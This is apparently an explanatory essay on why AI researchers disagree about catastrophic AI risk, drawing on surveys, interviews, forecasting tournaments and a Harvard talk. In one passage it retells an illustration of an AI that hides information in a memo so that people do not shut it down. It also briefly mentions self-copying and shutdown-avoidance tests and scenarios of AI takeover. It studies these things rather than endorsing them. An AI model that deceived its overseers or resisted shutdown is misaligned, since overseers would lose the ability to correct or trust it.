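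The two surveys also measured different things. Field asked respondents whether they knew particular terms and whether people overstate the risks, while AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about a broad subject and asked them for a probability. A researcher who puts the risks at 5% may still think people overstate them if most of what she reads puts them at 50%. She would count as unconcerned in Field's survey and as an average respondent in AI Impacts'.

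Small groups with extreme answers can also affect Field's correlation more than AI Impacts' medians. Seven such people can shift a correlation in a sample of 111, whereas a tenth of a sample can barely move a median, particularly when many others gave the same round number.

Neither survey can show why people who know more worry more. Studying the arguments may make people worried, or worry may lead people to study them. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and do not choose between them. Asking each person once cannot settle the question, because someone who became worried after studying the arguments could give the same answers as someone who studied them out of worry.

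### What people leave out

In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London reported a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. One open question asked respondents what worried them most about AI, without a list of answers that might suggest extinction to them. This is an advantage over AI Impacts' questions, because a concern that someone raises unprompted is probably one they already had.

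But a researcher who does not mention extinction has not denied that AI could cause it. Many car owners asked what worries them most about driving will write about repair costs or the state of the roads, though most know that people die in crashes. The open question asks for the top concern, so someone who worries most about misinformation will write about that, whether they see a 5% chance of extinction, have never heard the catastrophe argument or, like Ruth, have rejected it.

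In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked well down the list. Yet most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The figures match a survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter wanted to keep the present pace.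 Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose malicious use by people, 28.2% chose harm to the economy and institutions, and a smaller share chose systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. But more than 40% of the same researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

Some of them were probably thinking of a catastrophe that people cause with AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon, which Carlsmith's argument does not cover. Wanting a slowdown is also weak evidence that a researcher has engaged with the arguments. A researcher could want one because of job losses, cyberattacks or recent news, since the survey took place weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and days after OpenAI shelved a model on safety grounds. With 103 respondents, a result of about 55% could be ten points too high or too low by chance, so it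 does not establish that most AI researchers want a slowdown.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% of the Cybernews respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, so the answers to either question alone would give the wrong impression of the group.

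### People who did not answer

Most people invited to each of these surveys did not respond. This can cause non-response bias, a distortion that arises when people who skip a survey, or a question, differ in opinion from those who answer. A large sample does not prevent it. The London survey had over 4,000 respondents but a response rate of only 4%. Grace considers its methods weaker than hers in most respects, partly because its organisers excluded about 20% of completed responses and did not make clear how they chose whom to invite. She runs a competing survey, but its response rate was indeed higher, at 15%.

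In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 47% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, its share among everyone invited would be about 31%.

Several researchers told Scientific American they thought the survey leaned towards worried researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the society whose Fellows Etzioni polled, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed to unease about the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported both AI Impacts and campaigns about AI risk. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging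 Face, ignored the invitation because she does not usually answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, and she complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's objection about the assumption applies to the compulsory question, which required even people who think such machines impossible to say what would happen if they existed. It does not apply to the extinction questions, which did not ask anyone to assume this and produced medians of 5% or 10%. His refusal is a clear example of someone declining to take part because of his opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people who declined could give a reason. Only 12 people used it, and two of them gave a motive of this kind, such as not wanting long-term risks to take attention from present problems.

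Grace's main reply is that hardly anyone could have decided whether to take part on the basis of the risk questions. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and it offered $50 for a survey that usually took about 16 minutes. It did name the organisers and link to earlier surveys, so some people could have guessed that it would ask about risk. When AI Impacts sent invitations with different logos and affiliations in 2022, it saw no systematic difference in who replied, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it.

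Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Most had probably not reached the third page, where extinction first came up. Even if all 492 had left because they thought the danger negligible, 49% of people would still give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, down from 58%, and the median would drop just below 5%. The people who never opened the invitation could change the result more, and nobody can set a similar limit on their effect.

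Mitchell was right that senior people replied less often. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But 59% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as everyone else. People in industry also replied less often and gave the same median as academics. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, and people in Asia were slightly under-represented, so correcting for region would slightly increase the level of concern in the results. Statisticians can re-weight a sample for differences they can observe, but not for an opinion that kept someone from replying.

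Scientific American reports that Grace answered the charge about effective altruism by saying that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think and that she has written up the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. In the *FAQ* she adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please funders. This answers an accusation of dishonesty, but Dietterich objected to the choice of questions, and people can choose slanted questions in good faith.

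Dietterich also doubted that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely agrees, saying that the forecasts are probably not reliable and recommending that they be treated as rough estimates. She collected them because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The answers do show that this claim is false, regardless of how much the respondents had read.

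Non-response also affects estimates of how many researchers have studied the question, because people interested in a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines, which reassured Grace that enthusiasts did not dominate her survey. But if they were twice as likely to reply as other people, their share of the researchers invited would be about 5%.

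## Why researchers say they did not engage

Survey answers can show that a researcher has thought "a little" about smarter-than-human machines, but not what she thought or why she went no further. To ask about this, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. In each 40-to-60-minute interview, Gates presented two steps of the catastrophe argument and discussed the researcher's replies.

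According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates interviewed them before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when the subject was not yet constantly in the news.

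### Hearing the argument for the first time

About 76% of the researchers had heard of "AI safety" in some sense, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment". When Gates published *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), a first batch of eleven conversations, one reader concluded that many AI researchers know the arguments well and said that many had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most interviewees had hardly thought about the world fifty years ahead or heard of alignment. Gates had expected five of the eleven to have especially useful opinions on safety, and those five had thought about alignment far more than the rest.

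So in 2022 the typical researcher who had not engaged with the argument seems to have been more like Pete, who had never come across it, than Halima, who rejected it without reading it. Some who did not know the word "alignment" may still have known the idea.

Gates described two arguments to them. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Gates illustrated the second with an AI that runs a company and needs people to approve its plans. It notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it sends them a one-page memo that leaves something out. It hides the information because this helps it do its job, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

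Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both within an hour. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to do every human job would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. Some of the Fellows who chose "never" in Etzioni's poll might also have given an estimate in a longer conversation.

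Of the roughly 57 researchers who had not heard of alignment, 30 accepted the alignment argument, a little over half, compared with a little over 60% of those who had heard of it. If most people who have never met the argument were inclined to reject it, far fewer should have agreed. But some may have agreed out of politeness. Gates thinks the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects how open people are, whatever the quality of the arguments, and these researchers had agreed to spend an hour talking to a friendly stranger.

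Those who rejected the alignment argument gave several reasons:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- People have badly aligned goals too, and the world copes.
- Testing will catch faults before anyone releases a system.
- Nobody will give a system an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

The researchers mostly answered the shutdown argument by saying that designers would avoid such objectives, or that people and other AI systems would keep watch. These objections address the argument itself, so they count for more than a remark about doomsday cults. But those who raised them on first hearing the argument had not had time to learn how its defenders reply. Carlsmith's third premise, for example, concerns flawed systems that still look attractive to deploy. Anyone who relies on testing needs a reason to think the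 tests would expose the flaw.

Of the 55 researchers who told Gates whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of these wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Others said that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they were not at the forefront of such research, or that they would need to see examples in existing systems. Many interviewees assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general were dealing with the problem. An outsider who is reassured by such a researcher's lack of concern is relying on unnamed people who may not have examined the problem either.

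About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. The researchers' stated interest was a poor predictor of what they did next, so their stated reasons for not engaging may be unreliable too.

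The counts are also rough. An assistant sorted most of the answers into categories, and Gates checked only some of them. Gates also tended not to ask unconvinced researchers whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that researchers who accepted both arguments had more influential publications on average and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. This is some evidence against the idea that only marginal figures take the arguments seriously, but Gates examined dozens of relationships in a small sample, where a few would look strong by chance.

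Later interviewers talked to better-informed people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their field's strategy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and the main AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Neither study sampled ordinary conference authors at random, as Gates had, so they cannot show how many researchers like Pete remain.

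### Two researchers who changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, knew the argument for catastrophic AI risk years before he acted on it. His 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is partly about why he took so long. He had read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career.

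Bengio had several reasons for carrying on with his research. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected large benefits long before any danger. He also thought future systems would probably work quite differently, which made it hard to design safety measures for them. He was glad that other people studied the problem.

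He doesn't quite match any of the four invented researchers. He had engaged with the argument but, unlike Ruth, had not found a false premise, and he had postponed the question. Someone counting experts in 2019 might have treated him as an informed sceptic about the danger, though his doubt was mostly about timing.

ChatGPT undermined that reason. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. A shift like this can greatly change an estimate of the danger by itself. If a researcher thinks human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, and a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, she sees a 0.5% risk from AI that arrives in that period. If she raises the 5% to 90%, the risk becomes 9%, although she has not changed her mind about whether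 people could control it.

Bengio started reading more about AI safety only after he had become concerned. He concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, which worried him further. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether studying the arguments makes people worry or the reverse, but Bengio describes both happening to him.

Bengio also suggests a psychological explanation, that people want to believe their work is good, so they find it painful to consider that it might be contributing to something terrible and look for reassuring arguments instead. He warns that people on both sides, himself included, can be biased. But his explanation would fit an unworried researcher whether or not the danger was real, so it does not help an outsider decide whether it is.

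David Krueger, another AI researcher, gave a less personal explanation in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (New Scientist, April 2023). He recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime and assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about extinction. Karnofsky, from outside the field, had made the same assumption about researchers in 2007.

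After ten years in the field, Krueger thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and were working on narrower tasks, such as driving. When outsiders raised the danger again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, though in his experience the researchers often didn't know the arguments.

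Krueger had worked among these people, so his testimony carries some weight. His history is plausible and agrees with what Gates's interviewees said they had heard. But he wrote it after he had become convinced that the danger was real, which probably made it hard to remember his colleagues' calm as sensible. Bengio likewise calls his earlier self short-sighted, although the typical researcher in 2016 also thought human-level machines were decades away, which may have been a reasonable reading of the evidence.

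Accounts of the same conversion can also differ. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but Bengio writes in his own essay that his immediate reaction was to look for its failures. He also complains that a BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said. Both versions of his reaction may be true, but they could lead an outsider to different conclusions about whether evidence or emotion came first. And researchers who read Russell's book and stayed calm seldom have reason to write an essay about it, so these two stories cannot show how often reading leads to alarm.

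### Reasons for staying away

Many researchers mistrust long abstract arguments. Gates, cited by Field, says machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by people in their own discipline to philosophical writing. That preference is reasonable in a subject where convincing ideas often fail in experiments. Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, an experimentalist can doubt a long argument even if each step looks likely to her. However, the conclusion could be true on other grounds, so she has reason to give the argument little weight but not to think AI is safe. Her position is close to that of Oskar, who has no view.

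Others object that nobody can test the predictions. Bengio largely agrees. He writes that people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so they have no statistics on what is safe, and that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before drawing conclusions. He thinks they must instead reason with more uncertainty, as social scientists often do. Krueger adds that no safe experiment could settle whether a system will kill everyone. Some interviewees wanted only examples from existing systems, and their objection was reasonable in 2022. Researchers who give the same reason now should look at the shutdown experiments and the attack on Hugging Face, even if they decide that these show little.

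A related complaint is that believers dismiss all criticism as unserious. Psychological explanations like Bengio's make this worse, because people may respond to a sceptic's reasons by discussing his self-image, much as Velikovsky treated scientists' anger as a symptom. A sceptic would be right to stop arguing with people who reason like this, but should not assume that everyone who is worried about AI reasons this way.

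Others think the subject distracts from present harms. Tim van Erven, who regretted taking part in Grace's survey, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for more mundane and urgent problems. Critics have argued that a politician will remember only a few points from a meeting, and if one is human extinction, it may displace the advice not to use biased models for mortgage decisions.

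*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to that year's statement on extinction, accepts that recent progress has perhaps made it more likely that an AI will go rogue and wipe out humanity, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. It does not claim that AI is safe. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI says he is willing to work on reducing any risk, but thinks such an alarming statement should be more specific.

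At least one sceptic decided that his doubts obliged him to investigate. In *Existential risk I don't get it*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, he writes that the latest fears feel similar to a wave of warnings about ten years earlier. This is a rule of thumb like Halima's. But prominent scientists, including some he respected, now shared the fears, so he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" and arranged to talk to people who could explain the danger.

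### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports why members of the public disagreed with a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans online and asked them to explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher, Lance Bush, sorted their comments into themes, and another, David Moss, reviewed the results. A comment could fall under several themes.

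| Reason given | Share of the 342 | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | How AI ranks as a priority |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The outcome |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | The timing |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Loss of control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Varies |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | What AI can do |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Where the worry comes from |

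Fewer than a quarter of the people who disagreed said that AI would never cause extinction. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others thought climate change was more pressing. Some of them might therefore support measures against the danger. Younger people were more likely than older people to name other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%).

Some of the public's reasons resemble those of Gates's interviewees, particularly the belief that people will keep control. But the researchers talked about testing and oversight, while several members of the public said AI does only what people program it to do. One admitted not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just switch the computer off. These people are not AI researchers, so their answers do not represent the opinions of those who declined to sign.

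Few respondents openly relied on a rule of thumb about where the fear came from, but that does not mean people like Halima are rare. If asked to justify the "agree" she ticked in three seconds, she might well give the better-sounding reason that climate change matters more. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion, and that removing the objection they mention might not change it.

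### Careers and money

Each side suspects the other's motives. AI researchers earn their living and reputation from AI, so they have a reason not to look for evidence that it could be disastrous. Outsiders should therefore learn less from their reassurances than from their warnings. Suppose a researcher would publicly call AI safe 90% of the time if she believed it and 60% of the time if she privately thought it dangerous. Her reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as evidence that she believes it. If she calls AI dangerous instead, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.1, or 4, as evidence that she means it. Bengio's change of mind is therefore more informative than a colleague's reassurance, but it is evidence that he is sincere, and he could still be mistaken.

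The calculation is different for people who gain from warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, both signed the 2023 statement, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* treats it with suspicion. A claim that a company's product could endanger humanity also implies that the product is powerful. When Krueger (2026) wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, he was chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit he had founded to help society confront the risks of AI. He now has a professional interest in the danger, as AI companies have in their products, but his 2023 essay came first, and his beliefs may have led him to the job.

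Motives are also too easy to fit to any result. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Someone could say that company researchers exaggerate because they want to believe in their products. If the academics had been more worried, that person could have said that company researchers play down the danger to protect their salaries. Since motives could be used to explain either result, the reported result is not evidence that motives caused the difference.

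The disagreement also divides people whose working lives are very similar. Bengio and Krueger, who fear extinction from AI, both work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. So do Lajoie and Sridhar, who contributed to *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay rejecting the 2023 statement's emphasis. All four are professors with broadly the same academic incentives, so those incentives cannot explain their disagreement.

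## What changes when people read the arguments

Researchers' own accounts of why they never engaged with AI catastrophe arguments are unreliable. A more direct test is to give people the arguments and see whether their opinions change. If they are like Ruth, who has already weighed the argument and disagrees with it, reading it should change little, because they would reject it anyway. If they are like Pete, who had never come across it, their opinions should change a good deal.

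Pete might also change his mind for a bad reason, such as the writer's skill or a wish to please whoever gave him the text. Scott Alexander argued that a reader may find an unsound argument as convincing as a sound one. An average can also hide changes in individual views. If ten readers become more worried and ten become less worried by the same amount, the group's average stays the same.

### Five minutes with a warning

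Field ran a small version of this test inside his survey. After his respondents had rated nine statements about AI, the survey software gave each of them one of four short passages at random:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's "Myths and Moonshine", which sums up the worry that AI will pursue goals nobody intended
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, an older warning that mostly concerns other technologies
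- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither superhuman AI nor extinction and served as the comparison

The reading took under five minutes, and respondents then rated the statements again. They agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but none of the shifts was statistically significant. Because Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses, Field suggests that people hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them.

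His sample was too small to show this. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the passage, so if the software divided them evenly, each passage had about 22 readers. Before reading, the ratings for "overstated" had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. Suppose people's ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7. The changes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.92. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages, at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference would have to be about

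2.8 × 0.92 × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.78 points

A five-minute passage would therefore have had to close almost half the gap between academics and AI safety researchers on the same statement. If Russell's excerpt really lowered ratings by a quarter of a point more than the WIRED article did, Field had only about a one in seven chance of a significant result. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take over 200 readers per passage. The WIRED article was also about malicious use of AI, so it may have raised some readers' concern and narrowed the difference.

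Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing. This fits Gates's earlier observation that machine-learning researchers prefer technical writing from their own field. Field also quotes the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. A philosophical text may not persuade an engineer even if its argument is sound.

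Some readers explained what they disliked. One wrote that extending the trend in computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The first objection is a real argument against forecasts of very fast progress, such as Aschenbrenner's, but it does not address Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, on unintended aims and power-seeking.

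### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were specialists in these dangers, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and read one another's. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants could earn bonuses for persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting what others would predict.

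Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few people in either group changed their minds after reading the arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Someone who predicts next year's events may soon be embarrassed by a mistake, but most forecasters will not live to see a forecast for 2100 checked. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long term, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is awkward for the believers, but someone who sincerely thinks that AI will be dangerous only when it is much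 more capable would also make extreme forecasts only for the long term.

Participants gave the institute more ordinary explanations. One said that a single pandemic forecast took him about 90 minutes, and that feedback often came more than a week later, when he had forgotten the details. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation, but never through comments left at different times. According to a reader, 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments before, and that a couple of months was too short when they had a dozen other questions to answer. A participant quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues admitted that he had been unprepared to defend his view because he had forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

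Discussion brought some people closer together. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the arrival of advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of specialists' estimates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from one another, or simply drifted towards their group's average.

### Eighty hours with the other side

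The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out whether poor engagement explained the deadlock. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

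The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this the most important century in history. Most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant talked by video with somebody from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's views. The institute paid people by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

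| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question (end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes a severe harm of some kind within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
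| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell slightly while its median rose. The project multiplied the median sceptic's odds by 1.2, but reaching the concerned group's original estimate would have taken a factor of about 330.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments were mostly not the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said that governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected. One had thought more about how rarely other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the sixth gave no reason.

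That fifth participant's reason shows how narrow the question was. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines would not count, although AI catastrophe arguments cover it. The strict definition explains only part of the gap between the two sides, who were also far apart on the chance that AI would kill most people.

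It is normal for beliefs to change this little in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaboration, which is joint research by people who disagree. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

The sceptics had also already taken part in a four-month tournament without coming to share the specialists' worry, so anyone the arguments easily persuaded was probably no longer among them when the second project began. Researchers who have never encountered the arguments might respond quite differently.

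### What the two sides disagreed about

At the end of their study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to give the best arguments on both sides. Each group's version of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote themselves. Both groups' lists of sceptical arguments, for example, included the points that extinction needs many things to go wrong and that killing everybody is hard. But the sceptics' summaries left out a concerned participant's argument that survival also needs many things to go right. This omission matters because whichever outcome needs the longer list of conditions looks less likely.

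The sceptics had engaged with the argument, and their view now counts as disagreement. Most had given low estimates before they studied the question in depth and gave much the same estimates afterwards, so their initial opinions predicted their later ones well.

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill all humans, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

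The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how to interpret this. One pointed out that it is a difference in worldview only if the concerned also trust such arguments on other subjects, and that trusting them only for AI may be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it with a theory, so the concerned may rely on theory because of the position they hold, not because they are generally more inclined to trust it.

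The first reader then argued that an argument's failure to move smart people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that it is not good enough. It is some evidence, but their records do not make it that strong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions now have answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk.

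Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems could copy themselves without help and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

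Probability theory limits how much a sceptic can expect to change her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. If she thought she had a 20% chance of ending up at 1%, her estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%, however open-minded she is. For each group, another informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. If everyone waits for their peers to do so, an opinion can stay fixed long after there is reason to change it.

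### An evening at Harvard

A public audience changed its views more in about an hour. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

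*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The respondents' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This is roughly what one would expect if people who haven't engaged with the arguments don't know them. But before the talk, people who knew little gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. If the talk had only taught newcomers what the others already knew, the two groups' estimates should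 have stayed close together. Instead, the newcomers ended up more worried, so some of the change may have come from Soares's skill as a speaker, or from hearing more of one side than the other.

The event's main limitation is that people who chose to attend a talk with that title, and already saw a 50% chance of disaster, cannot show how doubters would respond. Only eight of the 89 were academics, not counting students and other university staff. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Their estimates would have had to fall by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise, which is unlikely, but some may have left because they were unconvinced.

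The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, comparing a talk that tends to raise estimates with one that is equally likely to raise or lower them. This is strong evidence that the talk changed people's estimates, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Why opinions hardly moved, and how to find out

Too little time could explain Field's result. About half of Gates's interviewees who replied months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that an hour of conversation does more than five minutes of reading, though Gates had no comparison group. Lack of time is a poor explanation for the sceptical forecasters, who had 80 hours, though Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer.

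Weak texts could also explain Field's result, because a fixed passage cannot answer a reader's own objection. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which AI conversations tailored to each person's reasons substantially and durably weakened conspiracy beliefs, which psychologists had long assumed were almost immune to evidence. However, conversation may be an imperfect test of the arguments, because people may also respond to who is arguing. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* analyses, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved towards its view more than people who thought it was human, though this is only a correlation.

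Considered disagreement and an entrenched worldview are harder to tell apart, because both leave a well-informed person where she started. A better experiment would recruit AI researchers who are doubtful and have not read the arguments, and look for different results under each explanation:

| Explanation for small shifts | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Readers with ten hours move much more than readers with five minutes |
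| Weak texts | Some texts, or conversations that answer a reader's objections, move people much more than others |
| Considered disagreement | Readers can restate the argument and name the step they reject, and evidence about that step moves them |
| Entrenched worldview | Readers stay put even after seeing the evidence they had said would change their minds |

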